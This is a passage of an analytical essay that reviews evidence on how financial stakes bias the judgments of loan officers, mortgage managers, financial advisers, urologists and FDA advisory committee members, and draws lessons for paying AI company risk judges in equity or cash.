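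Their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they accounted for differences between individual officers and between loan files, the gap shrank to 0.006 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point. That estimate is the more precise of the two and makes an increase of more than about one and a half points unlikely. The paper's introduction mentions an effect of up to 0.3 standard deviations, but the largest figure in the detailed results is about half that.

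Even a clear increase would have had several possible explanations, which Cole and colleagues could not tell apart. Officers who read a file less carefully may find fewer problems in it. They may also raise the score of a loan they plan to approve, because approving a loan they had scored badly would look foolish. Or they may persuade themselves that the loan is good, which would be motivated reasoning.

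Every contract in the experiment also tied an officer's pay to her verdict, so the results compare different stakes and include no disinterested judges. If the safety lead's shares affect her as volume pay affected these officers, they may change which models she approves more than her estimate of the risk. Cash pay would then mainly improve decisions, so it would matter most for the person who makes the final one.

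In *Do Loan Officer Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2012) studied an American bank that moved some of its loan officers from a salary to pay based on how much they lent. According to Cole and colleagues, the study found that officers on volume pay took more risk and that their loans performed worse. This is closer to the question about cash pay, because a salary does not depend on the verdict. But the bank gave a stake to people who had none, whereas an AI company would be taking one away. Removing a stake might have a smaller effect, since Chen and Gesche found that a bias can outlast the bonus that caused it. The new pay was also a commission rather than equity, and lending records show what officers decided, not what they believed.

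### Penalties, delays and something like equity

Instead of removing a judge's stake, one could pay her for being right, as the penalty contract does. Officers on this contract read more of each file, and the bank would have earned $149 to $176 more on each loan they approved, roughly 3% of a typical loan. They also seem to have approved fewer of the bad loans, but this result weakened when the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and files.

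A bank can run such a scheme because it soon learns whether its officers were right. More than 90% of the defaults in this data came within five months. An AI company could run one only for a judge's shorter-term forecasts.

In some sessions, officers had to pay to see most of a file. Those on the penalty contract bought more information than baseline officers when their reward came immediately, but not when it came three months later. For a risk judge with shares, the share price may rise within days of a release, while the harm from a dangerous model may take years to appear. If professionals give so little weight to money three months away, a distant fall in the share price may do little to make a judge careful.

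Officers on the penalty contract normally could not lose money over a session, however many bad loans they approved. In one version of the experiment, they started with 200 rupees that they could lose, which Cole and colleagues compare to giving an officer equity in the loan. Officers in this version seemed to work slightly harder and to approve about 3 percentage points fewer loans, but both differences could easily be chance.

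The officers' stake differed from the safety lead's equity because they lost money if a loan went bad but had no share in the bank's growth. The result offers little support for the argument that owning shares makes people careful because a disaster would make the shares fall, although 200 rupees is a very small sum compared with a career's savings. It does not show how the chance to gain from equity affects judgment.

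### What mortgage specialists did with their own money

People's private choices can reveal what they believe when their professional statements can't. Suppose a banker who sells mortgage investments tells clients that house prices will keep rising. She may believe it, or she may say it for her bonus. But her bonus doesn't depend on whether she buys a second home, so if she expects a crash, she has a strong reason to keep her own money out of housing.

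*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used this idea to test whether Wall Street saw the American housing crash coming. The researchers picked 400 managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference on securitisation, the business of bundling loans into investments that can be sold. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, and many priced mortgage investments as part of their jobs. The researchers traced the managers' homes through public records and compared them with the homes of 400 analysts who followed the shares of large companies outside homebuilding, and of 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

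House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Managers who expected the fall could have sold their homes, but moving is expensive and a crash is hard to time. More cautious managers could have avoided buying more property. Cheng and colleagues therefore counted purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes.

| Year | Purchases per 100 homeowners: securitization managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
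|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more than both other groups in all three years. After the researchers adjusted for age and for who already owned several homes, only one of these gaps, between managers and analysts in 2005, was too large to put down to chance. This is good evidence that the managers were no more cautious than other people, and weaker evidence that they were more optimistic.

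The managers also earned a lower return on housing and cash than the analysts between 2000 and 2010. The gap was 4.5 percentage points, under the researchers' assumptions about how each group financed its homes. Part of it came from the homes they already owned in 2000, but 2.7 points came from what they bought and sold afterwards.

The managers seem to have expected their high incomes to last, which makes it less likely that they foresaw a crash and bought homes anyway because their bonuses had made them rich. Their average income when they bought homes was 37% higher in 2004 to 2006 than in the four years before, compared with 16% for the analysts. A manager who expected the boom to end would also have expected the bonuses to end, and would have bought a cheaper home relative to her income. But the managers' homes cost 3.4 times their income on average from 2004 to 2006, up from 3.2 times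 before 2004. In 2007 and 2008, they sold more of the homes they had bought in the boom than the other groups did, and those who lost their jobs were especially likely to sell.

Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against the shares of housebuilders. The managers were also not risky borrowers. They could have known that many of the loans they bundled were bad without expecting house prices to fall across the country. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who put together mortgage investments called them garbage. Similarly, a safety lead might know that one safeguard is weak and still sincerely believe that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

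This study compared occupations and did not measure the effects of equity, bonuses or career concerns. The analysts often worked at the same kinds of firms as the managers and also received bonuses, so they had a stake in the finance industry even though their work was not about housing. The lawyers were closer to disinterested, but they knew less about mortgages. Still, if the managers were sincerely optimistic, regulators could not have obtained a withheld warning by making it safer for managers to speak.

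### Financial advisers who took their own advice

Financial advisers in Canada often charge clients nothing directly. Investment fund companies pay them commissions instead, so an adviser can earn more by recommending an expensive fund. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses records of more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two firms from 1999 to 2013. The data also cover how most of the advisers invested their own savings.

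Financial advisers' own funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, slightly more than the 2.35% their clients paid. If the advisers had recommended expensive funds only for the commission, they would have bought cheap ones for themselves. Both groups earned about 3% a year less than they would have from simple investments that track the market and carry similar risk. The average adviser, with an account of 112,100 Canadian dollars, lost about 3,400 dollars a year this way. The advisers also received commissions on their own purchases, but accounting for these barely changed the comparison.

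Several findings in the 2018 draft of the study make it unlikely that the advisers bought bad funds to win clients' trust by saying they owned the same ones. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser showed it to them. Advisers with more of their own money at stake, relative to their clients' money, invested more like their clients, even though they had the most to lose by buying bad funds for show. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves were, if anything, more expensive. Advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios.

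More than 400 of the advisers stopped advising during the study, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm. Although they no longer had clients to impress, they still bought actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments, and preferred funds that had recently done well. The average fees they paid fell slightly, but only because they moved some money into bonds, which cost less to manage. They also traded more often than before.

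These advisers seem to have sincerely believed their mistaken investment advice. The mortgage managers studied by Cheng and colleagues may have been similar. But people do not always give the advice they would follow themselves. Levitt and Syverson (2008), cited by Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that estate agents left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more. The agents apparently knew that waiting would bring a higher price, but advised their clients to sell too soon. Their commission distorted their advice but not their beliefs, so a different contract might have fixed the problem.

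The advisers were not all sincere either. In an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), Linnainmaa and colleagues reported that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves. They later warned that commissions may matter much more to some advisers than to others, and that advisers at other firms or in other countries may behave differently.

Previtero and Linnainmaa disclosed financial ties of their own. Five financial institutions provided data and 55,000 Canadian dollars of research support to the university where Previtero then worked, and Linnainmaa was a partner at an investment firm. A finding that commissions do less harm than people thought may suit companies that pay or receive them. But Linnainmaa stated that no outside party had a right to review the paper before publication, and the advisers' losses on their own savings are hard to attribute to these ties.

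It would be difficult to study AI risk judges in this way. If the safety lead expected a scandal that would hurt only her company, she could sell her shares beforehand, as far as the law and company rules allowed. But if she thought there was a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone, selling would not protect her, and the money would be useless if that happened. Keeping her shares would show only what she expects them to be worth if she survives. She might also keep them out of loyalty, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues looked at homes rather than trades in company stock.

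### Whether pay formed the beliefs

Pay can lead people to sincere beliefs. An adviser who earns commissions on expensive funds for ten years may come to believe in them and buy them for herself. Her purchases would show that her belief was sincere, but not whether the commissions caused it.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Foreseeing the crash would have been evidence that pay had not distorted the managers' beliefs, but the managers did not foresee it, and their pay may have been one of the reasons. Some of the results fit that explanation. Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that issued and sold mortgage investments, and the rest worked for firms that bought them. The sellers' housing and cash returned about 9 percentage points less than the buyers'. People whose jobs depended on selling these investments may have had the strongest reason to believe in them.

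However, the sellers may have been more optimistic before they took the job, or they may have picked up their optimism from colleagues. In a summary of their study, Cheng and colleagues suggest that some firms may even prefer to hire overly optimistic people because they cost less to motivate. They warn that changing how Wall Street pays its staff may not be enough to prevent another crisis.

The financial advisers offer a better test, because researchers can see how some of them invested before they earned any commissions. If earning commissions had led them to believe in expensive funds, their investments should have become worse after they started advising. Linnainmaa and colleagues found no sign of this among advisers who had first been clients of the firms. On a scale where 100 is the previous year's best-performing fund, the funds they bought had an average rank of 67 before they became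 advisers and 64 afterwards. The fees they paid also fell slightly.

This makes it unlikely that their own commissions created their beliefs, but pay could still have had a less direct effect. Some of these people may already have worked for the firm in another role. Others had probably used one of its advisers, and clients tend to buy the same funds as their adviser. They could have learned to like expensive funds from someone who earned commissions on those funds.

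Pay may also have affected who became an adviser and who stayed. If commissions are the only pay, people who believe in expensive funds can earn a good living with a clear conscience, while many who don't will quit or never start. Banning commissions would then change the advice only gradually, as new advisers joined.

Australia banned many of these payments in 2012, and Britain banned commissions in 2013. In 2015, the US president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ending conflicts of interest in financial advice would raise returns on retirement savings by a percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because advisers who already invest their own money badly would keep giving the same advice. They suggest educating advisers better or screening them more strictly instead.

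If AI risk judges are like these advisers, paying the current ones in cash instead of equity would change little. But the comparison is limited, because an adviser's belief in expensive funds is a general view about investing that she can form as an ordinary saver. The safety lead has to judge a particular model that did not exist when she joined the company, so she must have formed her opinion of it after joining.

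### Changing the judge instead of the pay

Nearly every adviser in the Canadian study earned commissions, but their advice varied. When Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by the returns on their own savings, the clients of the top tenth earned about 1.6 percentage points more a year than the clients of the bottom tenth. That is more than the gain the Council of Economic Advisers expected from removing conflicts of interest altogether. The two figures come from different countries and measure different things, since few clients could move from the worst advisers to the best. But they suggest that the choice of adviser can matter at least as much as how the adviser is paid.

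Clients did not seem to find the better advisers on their own. Advisers who bought expensive, poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than others. An AI company that chose its risk judges by reputation might choose no better than these clients did, because it would have even less evidence about who had judged well.

Some clients had to change advisers because theirs had died or retired. This comes close to an experiment that replaces the judge without changing the pay. While clients were with the old adviser, more than 5% of their purchases matched one that adviser made within a month, and about 1% matched one made by their future adviser. After the switch, the overlap with the new adviser rose more than fourfold. Since the clients' own tastes had not suddenly changed, the new adviser must have changed what they bought.

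Replacing an adviser therefore changed the advice but did not necessarily improve it. The new adviser came from the same profession and probably shared most of its mistaken beliefs. An AI company that replaced its safety lead with another enthusiastic employee might have the same problem, even if the new lead owned no shares.

The Indian loan officers also differed greatly under the same contracts. Officers at the 75th percentile of effort looked at 45% more sections of each file than those at the 25th. Cole and colleagues estimate that switching from baseline pay to the penalty contract raised the number by only 23%. Optimistic officers gave loans better scores, and overconfident officers read less. But pay affected optimists about as much as other officers, so choosing less optimistic judges would not make up for a bad contract.

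Choosing a good judge is also hard. Loan officers who disliked risk read more of each file, but they were more likely than others to approve bad loans. If an AI company appointed its most cautious employee, that person might work harder without judging any better.

Career concerns may explain some of the differences in effort. Officers aged 60 read about 10% less than those aged 30, perhaps because they had fewer promotions ahead of them. Officers at private banks, where good work may lead to faster promotion, read more than those at public banks. The researchers could not randomly assign age or employer, so other differences could be responsible. If the explanation is right, career ambition made these officers more careful, but it could make people less careful at an AI company whose leaders promote those who help it release models.

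A company could change those career incentives by rotating its judges. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) examines the rotation of loan officers. Cole and colleagues cite it among research showing that incentives affect how banks pass on and use information. Rotation could weaken the safety lead's motive to keep quiet about a flaw in models she has already approved. A colleague who takes over her files in six months may find the flaw and ask why she missed it, so she would do better to report it herself.

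Her successor would have no earlier approvals to defend, but would also know less about the models. The loan officers' results suggest that losing experience does not always matter much. The typical officer had ten years in the job, yet officers were right in only 64% of their decisions. An officer who approved every application would have been right 67% of the time, because four of every six came from borrowers who had repaid. But knowing the history may matter much more when judging an AI model than when judging a loan.

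## Do doctors and medical advisers without a stake judge differently?

Doctors sometimes own a share of the equipment they prescribe, which is about the closest medical equivalent to judging AI risk while holding shares in an AI company. In the best-known study, urologists who bought radiotherapy equipment more than doubled their use of it. Experts who advise the US government on new drugs are also a little more likely to favour a drug if they have ties to the industry, though this rarely changes a committee's verdict. Nearly all of this evidence is observational, meaning that researchers compared people who already had a stake with people who didn't, rather than assigning stakes at random. The studies also measured what doctors prescribed and how advisers voted, not what they privately believed.

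### Urologists who bought radiotherapy equipment

Doctors can usually manage early prostate cancer in several ways. They can remove the prostate, place radioactive seeds inside it (brachytherapy), aim shaped beams of radiation at the tumour from outside the body (intensity-modulated radiation therapy, or IMRT), suppress the hormones that feed the cancer, or hold off on treatment and monitor it (active surveillance). According to NEJM Journal Watch, IMRT costs considerably more than surgery or brachytherapy, and men with lower-risk cancers do very well whichever treatment they have first. Doctors therefore have a lot of discretion over which treatment to recommend, and money could influence their choice.

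American law generally stops doctors from referring patients to businesses they own, but an exception lets urology groups provide intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) themselves. Jean Mitchell of Georgetown University studied the effects in 2013, using claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. The ASCO Post's *Urologist Ownership of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Services Significantly Increases Use of Treatment* describes how she compared 35 private urology groups that acquired IMRT services between 2005 and 2010 with 35 similar groups that did not.

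Mitchell could have just compared the two sets of groups after the purchase, but the buyers might always have used more radiotherapy. Or she could have compared the buyers before and after, but IMRT might have been growing more popular everywhere. She did both at once, a method called difference-in-differences. The buyers' use of IMRT rose from 13.1% of patients to 32.3%, while the other groups' use rose from 14.3% to 15.6%. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives

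(32.3 − 13.1) − (15.6 − 14.3) = 17.9 percentage points.

After statistical adjustment the figure was 16.4 percentage points, or about one extra patient in six. This measures the effect of ownership only if the groups that bought the equipment would have changed as little as the other groups had they not bought it. If some bought it because they already planned to use more radiotherapy, the figure overstates the effect of ownership.

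| Treatment | Buyers, before | Buyers, after | Other groups, before | Other groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMRT | 13.1% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 15.6% |
| Brachytherapy | 18.6% | 5.6% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Surgery | 17.7% | 16.6% | 21.9% | 23.8% |
| Hormone treatment | 16.5% | 8.4% | 15.6% | 11.4% |
| Active surveillance | 26.7% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 27.4% |

The buyers seem to have replaced other treatments with IMRT, especially brachytherapy. They monitored as many men as before, so ownership seems to have affected which treatment they chose more than whether they treated someone.

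Mitchell also compared 11 of the buyers with urologists employed at 11 leading cancer centres. IMRT use rose from 9% to 42% among these buyers and stayed at about 8% at the cancer centres. This time the share of men the buyers monitored through active surveillance did fall, from 33.9% to 27.6%. But the cancer centres were already monitoring 44.3% of their patients before the private groups bought the equipment, so owning it can't explain that initial ten-point gap. The gap may reflect how the centres paid their doctors, which doctors chose to work there, or which patients they saw.

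Mitchell did not assess whether IMRT was the right treatment for each patient, as NEJM Journal Watch points out, or allow for patients who preferred a practice that offered both urology and radiotherapy. The American Society for Radiation Oncology funded the study, and radiation specialists had their own reasons to object to urologists owning the machines. But an audit by GAO, the US government's spending watchdog, found a similar pattern. Groups that referred patients to their own equipment performed about 80,000 IMRT services for prostate cancer in 2006 and 366,000 in 2010, while the number fell among other groups. Part of that growth came from more groups buying equipment, so it is weaker evidence than Mitchell's figures of how ownership changes a given doctor's decisions.

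### Owners who did not change

A urology practice in Pennsylvania studied its own patients and found that investing in a radiotherapy centre had no effect on how often it used radiotherapy. Liu, Zola and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Financial Interest in Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy*, compared 198 patients they diagnosed in the year before they invested in an IMRT centre with 146 they diagnosed in the year after. They used radiotherapy for 20.7% of the first group and 20.6% of the second.

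The authors owned the equipment, so they had an interest in finding that ownership did no harm. They also acknowledged that the study was small, but a rough calculation from their numbers suggests that the true change was at most about nine percentage points in either direction. The rise among Mitchell's buyers was 19 points, so it seems that something was different at this practice.

One possible reason is that radiation oncologists from a university department, rather than the urologists, made the final decision on whether each patient was suitable for radiotherapy, and they had no financial interest in the equipment. If that explains the result, an AI company could copy the arrangement by letting its safety lead keep her shares and giving the final decision to someone who has none. At Anthropic, by contrast, one of the two people who make the final decision is a chief executive with billions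 of dollars in shares.

In one awkward result from Pennsylvania, the share of men over 70 with cancers of intermediate aggressiveness who had radiotherapy rose from 41% to 68%. Liu and colleagues dismissed this as a difference of one patient, since 12 men had radiotherapy before the investment and 13 after. But the number of such men had fallen from 29 to 19, so the share did rise. The rise could still be chance, because the group was small and was one of several subgroups.

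Owners can also differ from other doctors before they own anything. *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* examined orthopaedic practices that bought their own scanners. These practices already ordered more scans than others before the purchase, which is a selection effect. In the year after it, their doctors' use of scans did not change substantially compared with that of doctors at practices without scanners. Comparing only owners with non-owners would have made ownership look like the cause of a difference that existed before the purchase.

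More treatment also isn't always worse treatment. *Impact of urologists' ownership of radiation equipment* (2017) studied older men, mostly in Texas, and found that practices that referred patients to their own equipment were more likely to treat cancer straight away and to use radiation. The researchers thought this might help men with dangerous cancers but overtreat men with mild ones. A difference in how owners behave doesn't by itself show which doctors are closer to the right answer.

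### Doctors who sold their share

Doctors who give up their ownership share are a closer comparison to risk judges who are paid in cash instead of equity. In *Urologist practice divestment from radiation vault ownership and treatment patterns*, Faraj, Kaufman and colleagues used Medicare claims for men diagnosed between 2010 and 2019. Of 72 urology practices that owned radiation vaults, the shielded rooms that house the machines, six gave up ownership during the study. The researchers used Mitchell's method in reverse, comparing how treatment changed at these six practices with how it changed at practices that remained owners.

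| Patients | Change in any treatment | Change in IMRT |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 13 points lower | 8 points lower, possibly chance |
| Men likely to die of something else within ten years | 28 points lower | 27 points lower |

Treatment fell most among the men in the second row, who had more than a 50% chance of dying from another cause within ten years and so had the least to gain from treating a slow cancer. This suggests that the doctors were making better decisions after giving up ownership, not just using their old machines less.

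This looks more hopeful than the experiment by Chen and Gesche, in which much of the bias remained after the bonus ended. But six practices is a very small sample, and they chose to give up their vaults. Some may have done so because they already meant to treat fewer men. Convenience may also have mattered, since a doctor may use a machine partly because it is down the corridor, and may have to send patients across town after selling it. Selling shares doesn't create that inconvenience for a safety lead, who still works in the same building with the same models. Even if the whole change was due to money, the study can't show how much bias remained, because nobody knows how these practices would have behaved if they had never been owners.

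Ownership may also affect how doctors respond to evidence that a treatment does not work. A major clinical trial found that a common knee operation did not help patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. *Selective Hearing* (Howard, David and Hockenberry, 2016) used records of every such operation in Florida from 1998 to 2010. It found that surgeons performed fewer of them after the trial, but the decline was smaller at surgery centres that doctors owned.

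The safety lead faces a similar situation when a new test suggests that her safeguards don't work. The owners acted on the evidence, but seem to have done so less than non-owners. As in the other studies, the reason is uncertain. Owners may have doubted the trial, or they may have believed it and kept operating for the income. They may also have had different patients, or have been more enthusiastic about the operation before they invested in a centre.

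### Advisers' votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The experts vote in public, and many have worked for drug companies or own shares in them. Researchers can therefore compare how experts with and without these ties judge the same drug at the same meeting, which is close to the comparison we would want for AI risk.

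*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 observational studies of medical advice. It combined three that covered 17,816 committee votes and found that members with financial conflicts of interest were 14% more likely to vote for a drug or device (margin of error 7% to 21%). If 60% of members without conflicts voted yes, about 68% of members with conflicts would.

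The review also covered guidelines, opinion pieces and reviews of research. Across all four types of document, those with conflicts were 26% more likely to be favourable. The gap was largest in opinion pieces, where writers have most freedom to interpret the evidence, though that estimate was very imprecise. If the pattern is real, it is a bad sign for judgments of AI risk, which also depend heavily on interpretation. But 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that could differ in other ways, such as the drug or patients they covered. In the version of the review published by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, the authors advise doctors and patients to rely mainly on documents whose writers have no financial conflicts.

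The type of tie seems to matter. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with ties only to the company seeking approval, members with ties to both the company and its competitors, and members with no ties. Her results are odds ratios, which are easier to follow if we suppose that a member with no ties has a 50% chance of voting yes.

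| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The company and its competitors | 1.16, possibly chance | 54% |
| The company alone | 1.49 | 60% |
| A seat on an advisory board, for the company alone | 4.97 | 83% |

Someone with ties to several competing companies may gain little from any one of them succeeding. AI companies could therefore also try replacing a risk judge's shares in her employer with shares in the whole industry. She would then gain less if her company released a model before its rivals. But she would still profit if all the companies took the same risk and investors approved, so this would do little about a danger that the whole industry underestimates.

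Pham-Kanter later told a conference that favourable votes rose from 50% to 85% among members who advised the company or had "some kind of financial or ownership stake", according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. That figure combines advisers and owners, and the large published effect is for advisory boards. A company probably invites experts onto its advisory board because they already like its work, and they may also make friends there. The 83% could therefore reflect selection and loyalty as well as money.

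*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than members without conflicts to vote for the drug under review. This is puzzling, because members voting for their own financial benefit would be expected to oppose a rival's product. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry. If so, removing the tie would not change the attitude. They found no clear effect for ties to the company whose drug was under review, but they had only 11 usable meetings for that analysis.

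### When a biased vote changes the verdict

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight, and stayed the same at four. The typical change at the 31 meetings was three votes. However, the majority did not switch sides at any meeting.

The figure of 31 meetings probably exaggerates the bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing their votes cuts the margin from 12 to 9, even if all 12 members voted on the merits. Many of the votes in the recount were unanimous, so some of the change comes from counting fewer votes, not from bias.

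A small bias can still matter when the evidence is finely balanced. Suppose a committee has 11 members who vote independently, and four of them have conflicts that make them 14% more likely to vote yes.

| Chance that a member without a conflict votes yes | Chance of approval if nobody has a conflict | Chance of approval if four members do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% |

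The bias changes about one verdict in 14 when members are evenly split, and almost none when the evidence clearly favours the drug. Real committee members also listen to one another, so a persuasive member with a conflict of interest could influence votes that a recount would treat as unbiased.

In two well-known cases, the votes were close enough that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have changed a result. In 2005, an FDA committee considered three painkillers that might cause heart problems. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the members who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues mention this meeting, which fell outside the period they studied. The other case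 concerned three cancer immunotherapies. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that members with conflicts voted to keep the drugs' approved uses more than three-quarters of the time, and the other members two-thirds of the time. One of six verdicts would have been different without the members who had conflicts. Cases like these attract attention because the votes were close, so they are a poor guide to how often excluding such members would change a result.

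People have drawn opposite conclusions from the unchanged verdicts. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the agency's supporters saw them as proof that its conflict rules were working. Peter Lurie, who led the study, replied that nobody would accept "any amount of conflict up to the point at which the overall outcome changes", and that courts would never allow it in a jury. In testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024), Lurie still called the relationship between conflicts and votes "small". Both positions can be right, because a bias that rarely changes a verdict may still be worth removing if it is easy to remove and the rare cases are serious.

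AI companies have less protection against a biased judge than the FDA does. At Anthropic, two people decide whether to release a model, so no majority of unconflicted colleagues can outvote them. The experts who draft the Risk Report are more like FDA committee members, because one expert's bias changes the decision only if it brings the estimated risk below the company's limit.

### Small stakes and skilled advisers

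The FDA results may also understate the effect of large shareholdings. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the agency automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, invested in an affected company. Of the investments whose value members reported, only 30% were above $25,000. The safety lead has $11.64 million in owned and promised shares, more than 100 times the FDA's dollar limit, so the agency would have excluded her.

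Stricter rules seem to have weakened the effect. The FDA tightened its limits on conflicts of interest in 2008, and Nejstgaard and colleagues note that the one study in their analysis covering only later meetings found a weaker association than the others. The new limits may have removed the worst conflicts, but the difference could also reflect other changes in the committees or the drugs they considered.

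Excluding people with industry ties may make an FDA advisory committee less skilled. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara collected data on FDA advisers' qualifications and research, and found that advisers with ties published more and won more government grants. They then used a statistical model of voting to separate each member's skill from the bias that went with their ties. Members with ties were more likely to vote for a drug, but they were also more skilled. According to the model, removing the ties but keeping the members would change their votes only slightly.

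These estimates depend on the model, because nobody can observe an adviser's skill or bias directly. They support one part of the case for letting AI risk judges hold equity, which is that the people with financial ties may be the people who know most. This is a stronger argument against excluding those people than against paying them in cash, because a company that paid the same experts cash of equal value could in principle remove the tie and keep the skill.

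Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reached a similarly cautious conclusion in a newer review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, which covered 18 studies from a search up to November 2024. The evidence that members' conflicts affected their votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant link. The results were much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

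Selection probably explains much of the difference between speakers and committee members. The FDA chooses the members and screens them for conflicts of interest, while companies can help friendly speakers to attend. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases of a company paying for a speaker's travel. An AI company that chose its own outside evaluators could likewise get favourable assessments without paying anyone to change their mind.

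The money may also go to an organisation instead of a person. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given less attention to members who speak for patients and consumers but work with groups that drug companies fund. Such a representative might own no shares and still worry about the group's next grant. Nonprofits that evaluate AI models could have the same problem if AI companies, or people who grew rich from them, paid most of their costs.

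### Bias when nobody's pay differs

Medical trials also provide evidence of bias that doesn't depend on a difference in pay. For *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (2012), Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, a co-author of the 2020 review of conflicts, and other researchers collected trials in which two assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, but only one knew which treatment the patient had received. On average, the assessors who knew judged the new treatment more favourably.

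Because both kinds of assessor judged the same patients, differences between patients can't explain the gap. Hope or expectation seems to have been enough to affect what the assessors saw. The finding shows that judges can be biased without being paid for a favourable verdict. It doesn't rule out every other private interest, because some of the assessors who knew which treatment patients had received may have worked more closely on the trial, and a success might have helped their careers.

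The usual remedy in medicine is to keep assessors from knowing which treatment a patient received, however the assessors are paid. AI companies could do this for some of their tests. For example, the people who grade a model's answers for signs of deception don't need to know whether the answers came from before or after the company added a new safeguard. It would be harder to hide this from the safety lead, who has to understand the whole system before she can judge it.

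Doctors' own medical care is another useful test, because a doctor who is ill gains nothing from a useless procedure. In *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (2021), the economists Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena compared the care that doctors received as patients in the US military's health system with that of other patients. The doctors' care followed medical guidelines only slightly more closely. So doctors seem to accept much the same unnecessary care as everyone else, like the Canadian financial advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves.

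This makes it less likely that wasteful medicine persists only because doctors profit from patients who know too little to object. But doctors who are patients may defer to the doctors treating them, so their treatment is weaker evidence of what they believe than an investment they picked alone.

Specialists' preferences are harder to interpret. Floyd Fowler and colleagues (2000) asked American urologists and radiation oncologists how they would treat the same kinds of prostate cancer. Nearly all the urologists preferred surgery for men with a long life expectancy, while most radiation oncologists thought radiotherapy was just as good. Both specialties had access to the same research, and their members could disagree without owning any treatment equipment.

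The survey shows that experts can disagree along professional lines, but it can't separate the possible causes. One is identity or training, since a surgeon has spent years learning an operation and has seen many patients recover from it. Each group also had a financial reason for its opinion, because surgeons earn money from surgery and radiation oncologists earn it from radiotherapy. And people who already preferred surgery may have been more likely to become surgeons.

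Guidelines on breast cancer screening raise the same problem. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of non-financial interests that met their review's criteria. It covered 12 guidelines, and panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, with a margin of error from slightly less likely to almost five times as likely. But radiologists earn part of their living from screening, as the reviewers acknowledge, so even this study may not be about a non-financial interest.

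The safety lead is in a similar position to these specialists. If she is more optimistic about her company's safeguards than a university researcher is, her training, her years of work on those safeguards and her pay could all be responsible. Replacing her equity with cash would not change her training or experience.

### Are strong beliefs a conflict of interest?

If people can be biased without a financial stake, their beliefs and loyalties might also count as conflicts of interest. A committee might then exclude someone for publicly defending a treatment, just as it would exclude someone for owning shares in the manufacturer.

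Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that nonfinancial interests should not count as conflicts of interest. They reasoned that everyone has beliefs, training and experience, and can't give them up the way they could give up shares. If these count as conflicts, every expert has one, and the term no longer helps in deciding whom to exclude. Companies and their allies could also use the term to discredit critics, or to suggest that financial conflicts are no different from other kinds. Bero and Grundy suggested dealing with nonfinancial interests in other ways, such as putting people with different perspectives on the same panel.

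Bero also co-wrote the 2020 review with Nejstgaard, which takes a similar view. The reviewers call it "problematic" to label personal beliefs as conflicts, because every researcher has preconceptions. They left out studies of religious beliefs, ethnicity, sex and personal experience of a disease, even where the original researchers had called these conflicts. A patient on a panel has a strong interest in how her illness is treated, but she also knows things about it that the other members don't.

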